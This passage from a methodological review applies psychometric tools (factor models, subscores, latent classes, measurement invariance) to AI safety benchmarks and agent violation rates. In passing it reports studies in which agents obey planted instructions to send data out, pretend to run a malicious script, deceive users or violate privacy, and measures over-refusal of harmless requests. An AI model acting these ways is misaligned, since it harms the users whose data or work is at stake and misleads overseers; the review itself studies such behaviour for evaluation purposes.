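| 3 | 77% | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | – | 2,286 | 582,976 |

All the criteria reject a single trait, but BIC favours two, while held-out prediction was still improving slightly at four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report three factors in their main analysis but say that only the presence of at least two is secure. The held-out test was also easier than it sounds, because an omitted model often had close relatives among those used for fitting. Alibaba alone developed 36 of the 192 models in the full study. Leaving out one developer family at a time would be a harder test.

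### What the three factors may measure

The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has the clearest meaning. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model can therefore raise its scores on the first two benchmarks and lower its score on the third just by refusing more often.

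If a tester simply averages the three benchmarks into a total score, they partly cancel out. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that higher meant stricter on all three, the average correlation between the benchmarks rose from −0.18 to 0.78. A 25-item test then reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

The names of the other two factors are less convincing. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are also collections of harmful requests, so based on content they should group with HarmBench. Instead, AdvBench groups with a health benchmark and Do-Not-Answer with a test of truthfulness. The groups do match how each benchmark scores responses.

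| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Large language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

With only eight benchmarks, the match could be a coincidence. But phrase matching may favour models that refuse in standard wording, which would make AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate regardless of what they were meant to test. The researchers could check this with little extra work by rescoring the existing AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge to see whether AdvBench joins the refusal factor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes this kind of check as a main purpose of factor analysis in AI evaluation, because factor analysis can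 show that a benchmark partly measures formatting or other artefacts.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also treat the factor names cautiously, as summaries of which benchmarks go together and not necessarily as validated constructs. They add that important safety claims based on these names would need evidence that different measures of the same factor agree and that the factor predicts behaviour.

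In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether measures of the same harm agree. They took five chat benchmarks that all draw their categories from AI companies' usage policies, and scored the responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' judging methods. The 13 models were small and openly available, and some had been altered to remove refusals. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the judging method changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed, but the judging method had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models. In an extreme case, one benchmark's judge rated 97% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe, while another's rated 12% of the same responses unsafe.

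They then applied the multitrait-multimethod approach, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. If fraud is a distinct trait, two benchmarks' rankings of models on fraud should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings on fraud and on other harms. Only 4 of 10 categories passed this test. Fraud and adult content did comparatively well, while privacy, political campaigning and hate did not. Thirteen models are too few to settle whether any one category is a distinct trait, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a category in a taxonomy corresponds to a trait.

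These studies tested chat models on single prompts, mostly grouped by content, such as fraud or health. They do not show that agents have separate traits for planted instructions, harmful requests and task pressure.

The multitrait-multimethod approach would work for causes of violations, however. A tester could put both planted instructions and harmful requests in emails and in code repositories. If susceptibility to planted instructions is a trait, agents' violation rates for planted instructions in email should correlate more strongly with their rates for planted instructions in code than with their rates for harmful requests in email. Using a different judge for each setting would make the test stricter, because a correlation between settings could not then come from a shared judge.

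### When ability is one of the traits

The traits that an exploratory model finds also depend on which benchmarks go into it. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, fitted a statistical model with several traits to results from 100 open-weight language models released by March 2025. The results covered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. The statistical model had no labels separating the reasoning benchmarks from the safety ones, yet it found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis produced the same two dimensions.

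This table gives the correlations between some benchmark scores and the two dimensions. Higher values on the safety dimension mean less safe, so a large negative correlation means that higher benchmark scores go with greater safety.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.14 | −0.90 |
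| XSTest | Refusing the right requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ's questions about stereotypes require a model to keep track of who did what, and a model that loses track will appear biased. WMDP rewards models for not knowing dangerous facts, so weaker models tend to score better. Neither score is very informative about safety as the other benchmarks measure it.

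A single benchmark can also mix the two dimensions. Most of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items are harmful requests disguised to trick the model, but 250 are harmless requests that check for needless refusals. The harmful items were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning, so two models with the same WildJailbreak score may differ in both safety and reasoning.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead found that harmless requests fell at the opposite end of the refusal factor. One likely reason is that their study included no reasoning benchmarks, so these items had no separate reasoning dimension to load on. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

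For the same reason, BenchMIRT's single safety dimension doesn't show that safety is one trait. Its dataset includes six reasoning benchmarks, and the difference between reasoning and safety may be large enough to hide smaller differences within safety. Agent tests probably still need some measure of ability, because otherwise an ability such as opening attachments could look like a safety trait that affects only certain causes.

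The two dimensions helped predict individual responses. BenchMIRT was 79% accurate at predicting whether a model would get a held-out question right, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on that benchmark. But the benchmark average was slightly better at ranking models on held-out questions.

### Mapping agents and items together

The latent space item response model, or LSIRM, looks for patterns without assigning loadings to traits. It starts from a one-trait model in which all items have equal discrimination, then places every model and every item on a shared map:

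log-odds of success = model's level + item's easiness − distance between them

Suppose an agent has a level of 2 and two items each have an easiness of 0. The first item is 0.5 units from the agent, so the log-odds are 1.5 and the agent is safe 82% of the time. The second is 3 units away, so the log-odds are −1 and the figure falls to 27%. Another agent with the same level could be close to the second item and far from the first. Positions on the map matter only through these distances, so rotating or flipping the map changes nothing, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

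*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BBH, a test of reasoning. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

On the map, items from a task about following directions also formed two separate groups that had little to do with the skills the test was meant to measure. One group contained all 145 items whose correct answer was "No", and the other contained all 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". In a further experiment on four benchmarks with 18 models, this kind of grouping was stronger when the researchers scored option labels, such as A or B, than when they scored the text of the options.

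Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost on BBH from its tendency to do better on items with particular answers. Two models' totals differed by 14 correct answers, but removing this effect from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. Because the tendency repeated across thousands of items, a tester could easily have mistaken it for a difference in ability.

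A map of agents and safety scenarios could reveal groups that nobody had thought of in advance. The map supports cause-specific traits if scenarios cluster by cause, but if they cluster by email, template or judge, the apparent traits probably come from the test. Testers should label each scenario with all of these properties before naming any group. But the method has to estimate a position for every agent and scenario, and a study of a dozen agents would provide little data for that.

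### Do separate cause scores tell more than the total?

Two traits can be statistically distinct but so closely related that separate scores are no use for describing an individual agent. Exam boards have the same problem when they report subscores, such as marks for maths and science within one test. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed judging a subscore by how accurately it estimates what it is meant to measure.

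For agents, the target is the true cause score: the violation rate an agent would have over an unlimited number of similar scenarios for that cause. The tester can estimate it from the agent's observed score for that cause or from its total across all causes. For each estimate, Haberman's method calculates the proportion of squared error removed, compared with guessing the average for every agent. For the cause score, this proportion equals its reliability. For the total, it is:

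(correlation between true cause score and true total)² × reliability of the total

The cause score is worth reporting only if its figure is higher than the total's. Even a fairly long test can fail this condition. Sinharay and colleagues describe an exam for teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. For science, the figure was 0.72 using the science score and 0.79 using the total, so the total was the better guide to a candidate's knowledge of science. Maths was the only subject whose own score did better, at 0.85 against 0.76.

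Sinharay and colleagues also report that 16 of 25 real tests had no subscores worth reporting. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 items and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. Here a true correlation means one corrected for random error in both scores. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, reduced the test to an approximation:

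value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × true correlation with the rest of the test

A ratio above 1 means that the subscore adds information beyond the total score. The formula is useful for planning, but it comes from simulations of human exams. With few agents, the reliabilities and correlations will be uncertain, so testers should also check whether a ratio above 1 could be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) provides significance tests for this.

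When a subscore fails, the tester can combine it with the total in a weighted average. In the teachers' exam, this raised the figure for science to 0.83. For agents, it would pull each cause score towards the value predicted from the agent's overall level. The resulting profile would be flatter but more accurate, though it still could not show distinctions that the items do not measure.

### The reliability of a difference between two causes

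A claim about a profile's shape is harder to support than a claim about a single cause score, because it concerns the difference between scores. Suppose an agent test gives one score for planted instructions and another for task pressure. Each has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so 0.8 of the variance is true and 0.2 is error. If the errors are independent, their variances add when we subtract one score from the other, so the difference has an error variance of 0.4. Its true variance is 2 × 0.8 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two true scores.

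If ρ is 0.95, the true variance is 0.08 and the reliability is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. If ρ is 0.5, the true variance is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The table also gives the point where the cause score and the total are equally accurate by Haberman's test.

| True correlation | Accuracy of cause score | Accuracy of total | Reliability of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
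| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Even when a cause score narrowly passes Haberman's test, more than half the variance in the difference between causes can therefore be error. Raising the reliability of the difference to 0.8 would take twice as many similar items if the true correlation is 0.5, and 20 times as many if it is 0.95.

Sinharay and colleagues show that an unreliable difference between a person's scores often doesn't recur on a similar test. They split the teachers' exam into three similar forms with ten maths and ten science questions each. On one form, 384 people did well in maths and badly in science. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them scored higher in maths than in science. Among 373 people with the opposite pattern, only about half scored higher in science on another form. Similarly, a weakness that a developer finds in an agent using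 ten scenarios could easily be due to chance, in which case the agent wouldn't need retraining to fix it.

*Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) argues that textbooks have often dismissed difference scores as too unreliable to use because of unfavourable assumptions, including independent errors and equal spread in the two scores. When testers pair every task with every cause, the errors will often be related, and subtraction then removes much of the error that the two scores share. In the example with a true correlation of 0.5, errors that correlate at 0.5 would raise the reliability of the difference from 0.67 to 0.80.

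The difference between two scores can also be more reliable when one varies more across agents than the other, but this helps less with profiles. If pressure scores vary far more between agents than planted-instruction scores do, the difference mostly reflects the pressure score. It may be very reliable and still reveal little about the shape of an agent's profile.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* tested eight models as agents under three sources of pressure, which were the models' own targets, user requests and third parties. Violation rates with the models' own targets correlate at 0.85 with rates under user requests and at 0.86 with rates under third-party pressure, and the last two correlate at 0.92. At correlations this high, separate scores usually add little, although some of the agreement may come from using the same kinds of task for all three sources. The rates also vary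 more across models under third-party pressure (standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points) than with the models' own targets (6.3). With only eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.36 to 0.97, so the scores could be nearly redundant or well worth reporting separately.

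## Testing whether agents fall into distinct classes

Trait models assume that agents differ by degree. Agents might instead fall into a few distinct kinds. For example, one kind might obey planted instructions but refuse harmful requests, and another might do the opposite. Testers can look for such groups with latent class analysis. A latent class is an unobserved group whose members share the same violation probabilities, so a tester who knew an agent's class would know its expected profile.

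Latent class analysis dates from 1950 and is now common in psychology. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) covers 313 uses of it. No published study appears to have applied it to agents' violations, and the nearest evidence comes mostly from chat models' answers to questionnaires.

### From violations to class membership

Suppose a test has one item for each of four causes, and 1 again means a violation. A latent class model has two sets of parameters: the size of each class, π, and the probability p that members of a class commit a violation on each item. The probability of an agent's whole record is

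P(record) = Σ over classes c of π_c × Π over items i of p_ic^x_i × (1 − p_ic)^(1 − x_i)

where x_i is the agent's entry for item i. The formula multiplies the probabilities across items within each class, then adds up the classes in proportion to their sizes. This table uses invented values.

| Cause | Class 1 (60% of agents) | Class 2 (40% of agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 60% | 20% |
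| Harmful request | 10% | 40% |
| Task pressure | 20% | 50% |
| False tool result | 50% | 30% |

Agent X commits violations only on the planted instruction and the false tool result. The probability of that record is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216 in class 1 and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.018 in class 2. Multiplying by the class sizes, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.1296 and 0.0072. The probability that X belongs to class 1 is 0.1296/(0.1296 + 0.0072), or 95%.

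Agent Y gives in to the planted instruction and to task pressure. This record is less typical of either class, and the agent has a 66% probability of belonging to class 1. Agent Z gives in to the harmful request and to task pressure, and has a 5% probability of belonging to class 1.

In practice the tester knows neither the classes nor their violation probabilities. The usual method, called expectation-maximization, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

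1. Calculate each agent's membership probabilities from the current parameters, as above.
2. Update the parameters, counting each agent towards each class in proportion to its membership.

If X, Y and Z were the whole dataset, the new size of class 1 would be (0.95 + 0.66 + 0.05)/3, or 55%. X and Y obeyed the planted instruction and Z did not, so the new probability that a class 1 agent obeys it would be (0.95 + 0.66)/(0.95 + 0.66 + 0.05), or 97%. A few agents can move an estimate a long way, in this case up from 60%. The tester repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

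As in the 2PL, near-identical scenarios make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the tester replaced each item with five near-identical variants and Y behaved the same way on all five, Y's probability of belonging to class 1 would rise from 66% to 84% without any new evidence.

### Latent profiles for violation rates

Testers often have a violation rate for each cause rather than a single yes-or-no result. Latent profile analysis is the version of latent class analysis for continuous measurements like these. Each class has a mean and variance for each cause's violation rate, and the model usually assumes that rates within a class are normally distributed.

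That assumption fits violation rates poorly, because many agents have rates of exactly zero. A model that estimates a separate variance for each class may put all the zeros in one class and shrink its variance until the fit looks excellent. This happened in *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries* (2026), a study of people's media use. Its most flexible model had the lowest BIC only because it fitted a tiny variance to people who recorded nothing. The researchers kept a model with equal variances for their main analysis.

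A tester who has the raw counts can model the number of violations out of the number of exposures instead of assuming a normal distribution. Zero violations in 5 episodes then counts as weaker evidence of safety than zero in 100, although both rates are zero.

### Choosing the number of classes

Analysts start with one class and add more until the improvement no longer justifies the extra parameters. BIC, which earlier sections used to compare trait models, is

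BIC = m ln N − 2 ln L

where m is the number of parameters, N is the number of agents and L is the highest likelihood the model can reach.

The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test is an alternative. To test three classes against two, the tester fits a two-class model to the real data, simulates several hundred datasets from it, and fits both a two-class and a three-class model to each. If the third class improves the fit to the real data more than it does in 95% of the simulations, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

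Both methods need the best solution for each number of classes, but expectation-maximization can stop at a poor one. Testers therefore run it from many random starting points and check that several reach the same highest likelihood. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026), which classified fictional people written by a language model, added starting points whenever a comparison failed this check. More starts don't help if the data are too sparse. *Perceived barriers to pre-exposure prophylaxis use among HIV-negative men* used 12 yes-or-no questions, which have 4,096 possible answer patterns. Even with 100 random starts, the researchers could not identify a solution with more than two classes.

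Sorgente and colleagues point out that a model can fit the data well and still leave it unclear which class each agent belongs to. Testers should publish each agent's membership probabilities, because a list of class assignments doesn't show which ones are doubtful. Entropy, a common summary of these probabilities, ranges from 0 when membership is a guess to 1 when it is certain.

The most useful check is whether agents fall into the same classes on new tasks. A tester can divide the tasks for each cause into two sets, fit the model to each set and compare the agents' classes. With two equally large classes, about half the agents would match by chance. The two sets should contain different kinds of task, such as email in one and code in the other, so that a class can't recur merely because its members are careless with email.

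### Classes that differ only in severity

Suppose a model finds one class with violation rates of 10%, 5% and 8% for three causes, and another with rates of 30%, 25% and 28%. The second class is 20 percentage points worse on every cause, so the two profiles are parallel and differ in level but not in shape. The classes only divide the agents into safer and less safe groups, and a single score would do that in more detail.

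*ForesightSafety-SAGE* describes tiers of this kind among its 12 agents, including a middle tier of five with unsafe rates near 50%. The tiers come from overall rates, so they can't show whether the agents have different weaknesses.

If classes have profiles with different shapes, those profiles cross or at least diverge. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* reports rates for four kinds of violation, and the profiles cross. The violations are grouped by rule rather than by cause, but the same method applies. The entries are percentages.

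| Model | Rule violation | Deception | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 1.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.3 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| o3-mini | 28.7 | 28.1 | 39.3 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 22.9 | 57.0 | 35.4 |

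GLM-5 has the lowest rate in three columns and the highest in the fourth, privacy. GPT-5.4 has the second-lowest rate in the same three columns and a slightly above-average rate on privacy. These two models might form a class, but GLM-5's rates are uncertain because it often takes no action.

Even classes with different patterns of answers may result from how the test is worded. *Sparse Latent Class Analysis For Dichotomous Responses* (2026) found eight classes in people's answers to 56 questions about their social roles. Neighbouring classes differed in severity and in which parts of life caused trouble, but also in how people reacted to positively and negatively worded questions. Agents could form classes in the same way if some react strongly to a safety warning and others ignore it.

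### When a class model fits a continuous trait

A class model can fit well even if no classes exist. Suppose two classes of sizes π and 1 − π differ by d₁ percentage points on one cause and d₂ on another. If nothing else links the two causes, the covariance between them across agents is

Cov = π(1 − π) × d₁ × d₂

If a continuous trait moves the rates for two causes by a₁ and a₂ points per standard deviation, the covariance between the rates is a₁ × a₂. A trait that moves both rates by 10 points gives a covariance of 10 × 10 = 100. Two equally sized classes that are 20 points apart on both causes give the same covariance, 0.25 × 20 × 20 = 100. Correlations between causes therefore can't distinguish two classes from one trait, however many agents the tester has.

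If agents belong to two well-separated classes, few should fall between them, whereas if they vary along a normally distributed trait, most should be near the middle. A tester can compare the two models by fitting both to the same responses and checking which has the lower BIC. A better method is to check which model assigns a higher probability to the responses of agents left out of the fitting.

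*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* made this comparison for a questionnaire on extraversion, which psychologists regard as a continuous trait. Among the class models, the one with three classes had the best BIC and a respectable entropy of 0.79. But the one-trait model had a better BIC (10,063, compared with 10,464) and used 35 parameters instead of 86. An analyst who had tried only class models would have reported three types of people. For a second questionnaire, whose items had no meaning, class models fitted better than a single trait. So even when class models fit better, the classes may reflect habits of answering.

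For a stricter comparison, a tester can simulate agents from the fitted one-trait model and run the same class analysis on them. If the simulated agents produce classes as clear as the real ones, the real classes are not evidence of distinct kinds. Models that allow differences of degree within each class are also worth trying, since agents may differ in both kind and degree.

Work on chat models hasn't settled the question. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that one continuous component explained 47.1% of the variance in their scores. The component partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about having feelings and a body. The result is consistent with a continuous trait, but by the formula above, two classes could also produce one dominant component.

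### Too few agents for the parameters

A model with three classes and eight causes has 24 violation probabilities and two free class sizes (the third follows from the other two), or 26 parameters. A study of 12 agents might have to estimate each class's eight probabilities from only three or four agents. Running more episodes makes the estimates of each agent's violation rates more precise but doesn't add agents. The number of agents needed depends on the study design, but the eight agents in the table above are clearly too few.

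We can see this by fitting profile models to that table, with each column's variance the same in every profile. The two-profile model separates GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 from the rest. The three-profile model also gives Qwen2.5-7B its own profile, and the four-profile model does the same for o3-mini. A full search over groupings could only lower the BIC of these models further.

| Model | Parameters | BIC compared with one profile |
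|---|---|---|
| One profile | 8 | 0 |
| Two profiles | 13 | −16 |
| Three profiles | 18 | −40 |
| Four profiles | 23 | −57 |
| One continuous trait | 12 | −21 |

BIC keeps falling as more profiles are added, even when some contain only one agent. With eight profiles, every agent would match its own profile exactly, so the variances would be zero and BIC would fall without limit. A model with one continuous trait, in which privacy runs in the opposite direction to the other three columns, does better than two profiles but worse than three. Profiles can therefore cross even when agents differ only in degree, and these data can't show whether GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 are a distinct kind of agent.

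The nearest published precedent had too few models for the number of profiles it fitted. Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, gave nine chat models 640 statements about hierarchy, equality, individualism and fate. They reduced each model's answers to four scores and ran a latent profile analysis, using BIC to select the number of profiles from a range of two to six. Six, the most they allowed, gave the best BIC, and three of the six profiles contained one model each. In the analysis as they write it, each profile has its own variances and covariances, so six profiles require 89 parameters, estimated from only 36 scores. They gave the profiles names such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and took them as signs of coherent worldviews. But a profile with one member can fit that member perfectly, so this kind of analysis would probably have produced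 several profiles from almost any nine models.

### Classes of agents and classes of episodes

Episodes are far more plentiful than agents. Sah and colleagues recorded 2,970 episodes from only a few models, which would be a large sample for a latent class analysis. But the classes would be kinds of episode rather than kinds of agent. One class might contain episodes in which the agent invented a customer's identity, and another those in which it acted without confirmation. *Exploring Typologies of Immediacy Events in Psychodynamic Therapy* similarly classified moments in therapy sessions rather than people.

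Classes of episodes help identify what goes wrong, but they don't show that there are different kinds of agent, because every agent might produce the same mix of episodes. Episodes from one agent are also not independent, so treating 2,970 episodes as 2,970 separate cases will overstate the evidence for differences that rest on a handful of models.

A two-level model deals with both problems. The lower level sorts episodes into kinds, and the upper level sorts agents into classes by how often they produce each kind. In one class, 80% of episodes might be safe, 15% might involve obeying a planted instruction and 5% might involve inventing data. In another, the last two figures might be reversed. The two classes would have the same overall violation rate but different weaknesses. The lower level can draw on thousands of episodes, but the upper level still has only one case per agent.

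The analysis also needs to account for tasks. *SafetyDrift* tentatively suggested that tasks matter more than the choice of language model. If so, a class of episodes may reflect little more than the kind of task, and agents that received more tasks of that kind would appear to belong to the same class.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups failures without such a model. The method records which models pass and fail each test, then groups tests with similar patterns. With 18 models it sorted 1,253 difficult questions into 25 groups, and with five models it sorted 363 conversations into six. The groups may help a developer choose what to test next, but they don't divide the models into classes because they are groups of tests.

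Saban's study of agents comes closer to testing for distinct classes. Saban recorded 630 runs of three models on a software task whose last stage contained an instruction to send data out. The runs covered three kinds of attack. Saban then grouped the nine combinations of model and attack by how often a language-model judge reported success and how often the agent actually ran the network command, and found three profiles.

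| Profile | Combinations it contains | Judge reported success | Command really ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge failure | All three models, one attack | 73–100% | 0% |
| Partial refusal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other two attacks | 0% | 13–30% |
| Compliance | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the other two attacks | 66–96% | 58–98% |

Each model appears in two profiles, so the profiles can't be classes of models. One profile reflects the judge's mistakes, because the agents had only described the malicious script or pretended to run it. The other two show a large difference between Sonnet and the GPT models, but three models from two developers are too few to tell whether the difference reflects a kind of agent, a developer or Sonnet alone.

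Saban checked the 25 groups of questions by resampling the questions 50 times and found almost perfect agreement. Saban used the same 18 models throughout and left resampling them to future work, although that would be the more important check for a claim about classes of agents.

### Are the classes only developer families?

Models from one developer share training data and methods, which may make them resemble one another even if agents don't fall into general classes. *MindShift* (2025) gave chat models a clinical personality questionnaire and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map, where models from the same family tended to be close together. Versions trained to follow instructions were separated from versions of the same models without that training.

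Suppose a study of 12 agents, three from each of four developers, finds two classes of six, and each class consists of all the agents from two developers. There are 924 ways to choose six agents from 12, and only six of them keep each developer's agents together. If class had nothing to do with developer, the probability of such a split would be 6/924, or about 0.6%. The classes would almost certainly reflect the developers, and the study would have four independent cases instead of 12.

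*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) is the most direct study of tendencies shared by a developer's models. It tests chat models, which choose between preset responses to short scenarios. The original February version tested nine models and claimed to detect tendencies that "outlive individual model versions". The revised version covers 18 models from six developers and 18 dimensions of behaviour, and its results support a narrower claim.

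On 14 of the dimensions, one end of the scale is a clear failure, such as sycophancy or overconfidence. Developers ranked similarly across these 14, with a Kendall's W of 0.527, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between pairs of dimensions. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14, and Meta came fifth on 10. Rankings did not reliably agree across dimensions with no right answer, such as ideological leanings, but there were at most four of these.

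Consistent rankings are evidence that developers differ in overall level. If Anthropic does well on nearly every dimension and Meta does badly on most, their profiles are roughly parallel. If developers had different strengths and weaknesses, their ranks would change from one dimension to the next, which would lower W. The study therefore suggests that some developers' models generally behave better in these scenarios, but it gives little support for a signature, meaning a profile with a distinctive shape.

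Models from the same developer also differed about as much as models from different developers, so a model's profile is hard to predict from its developer. In a check on one dimension, which measured whether models give weak and strong arguments equal weight, the developer accounted for only about 1% of the variance in scores.

Scores also changed across versions. In four major upgrades, the later generation had fewer failures in 26 of 30 comparisons. Developers could still keep their relative positions if they all improved at a similar pace. Testing that would require ranking developers separately on their older and newer models and comparing the two rankings. Similar rankings across dimensions in one pooled set of models don't show whether developers kept their positions from one generation to the next.

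*ForesightSafety-SAGE*, which did test agents, also found differences between versions in the same family, and the size of the improvement varied by family. A tester who finds apparent classes should therefore check whether any families are split between classes and whether any classes contain agents from several developers. Refitting the model without each family in turn shows whether a class depends on one developer. The tester can then predict each agent's violations on new tasks twice, once from its class and once from the average of its developer's other agents. If the class predictions are no more accurate, the tester learns nothing more from an agent's class than from its developer's name.

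## Testing whether scores mean the same across developers, prompts and versions

Ranking agents from several developers requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score indicates the same thing for every agent. Without it, a good score may reflect only familiarity with the test. Psychometricians usually check for invariance when they use a questionnaire in a new country or age group.

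### Meredith's definition

William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the set of item responses, ξ is the latent trait, g is a group and F is a probability distribution. Once we know an agent's trait level, learning its group tells us nothing more about how it will respond. For one yes-or-no item, this means that P(safe | θ, group) = P(safe | θ), so the item has the same curve in every group.

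A test can be invariant even when groups differ in the trait itself. If one developer's agents are mostly safer, they will pass more items. Invariance fails only when agents from different groups have the same trait level but different chances of passing an item.

### A ladder of tests

In the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, an item's curve depends only on its discrimination and difficulty, so testers can check invariance in steps, each of which permits more comparisons.

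| What the groups share | Usual name | What testers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| The same items reflect the same traits | Configural | Which traits exist in each group, but not scores |
| Also equal discriminations | Metric | Differences between agents within a group, and how traits relate to other measures |
| Also equal difficulties | Scalar | Trait levels of agents from different groups, and group averages |

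Suppose a set of items has a discrimination of 2 for developer P's agents and 0.5 for developer Q's. One unit of the trait then multiplies the odds of safe behaviour by 7.4 for P's agents and by 1.6 for Q's, so the same gap in scores means different things for the two developers. If the discriminations match but the difficulties don't, gaps between scores can be compared across developers but the scores themselves can't, because the two scales have different zero points, like Celsius and kelvin.

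The tester first fits the model with separate discriminations and difficulties for each group, then makes the discriminations equal across groups and lets the spread of trait levels differ. Finally, the tester also makes the difficulties equal and lets the average trait levels differ. *Inequality in socio-emotional skills* explains that a level of invariance holds if the extra restrictions don't make the fit significantly worse. With 30 items, each of the last two steps removes 29 parameters.

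Questionnaires with several ordered answers need an extra step, because the boundaries between answers can also shift. *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* tests those boundaries before it tests the discriminations. A yes-or-no item has only one boundary, which its difficulty already describes.

### Groups of agents and conditions for the same agents

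Each agent has one developer and either open or closed weights, so these properties divide agents into separate groups. But a tester can test every agent with every wording, language and scaffold. If 12 agents take a test in two wordings, the response matrix has 24 rows but only 12 agents. Analyzing the rows as 24 independent agents will give wrong standard errors and lose the main advantage of the design, which is that each agent serves as its own control.

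The tester needs a repeated-measures model, which links the rows that belong to the same agent. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, fitted one to chat models' responses to harmful requests in ten languages:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's safety in English, and δ is how much it changes in another language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the other language's overall effect on difficulty.
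- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- α is the prompt's discrimination, which the model assumes is the same in every language.

The same formula would work for wordings or scaffolds. A large τ means an item has changed relative to the other items, which is a failure of invariance. A large δ means the agent itself behaves differently in the new condition, as when a scaffold makes one model safer and another less safe. Either would undermine a claim that the agent's profile is stable. A tester can rewrite an item with a large τ but has to report a large δ as a fact about the agent.

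The data can't show whether a condition makes every agent safer or every item easier, because both produce the same responses. If a safety warning raises all agents' log-odds of safe behaviour by the same amount, whether to call this a change in the agents or in the test is a matter of convention.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 16 models at various sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected 1.9 million responses. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, whereas GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. A ranking in one language may therefore not hold in another. Configurations of the same model behaved almost identically, so the study has closer to 16 independent cases than 61. When the researchers used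 one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16, about the same proportion.

Individual prompts also shifted in difficulty. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts tested for shifts had become harder by more than the size of the language's overall effect, compared with 17–27% in seven of the other languages. Six of the most extreme cases were clear mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The assumption of equal discriminations also looks doubtful, because in a separate check typical prompts showed signs of unequal discrimination in more than half of the nine other languages.

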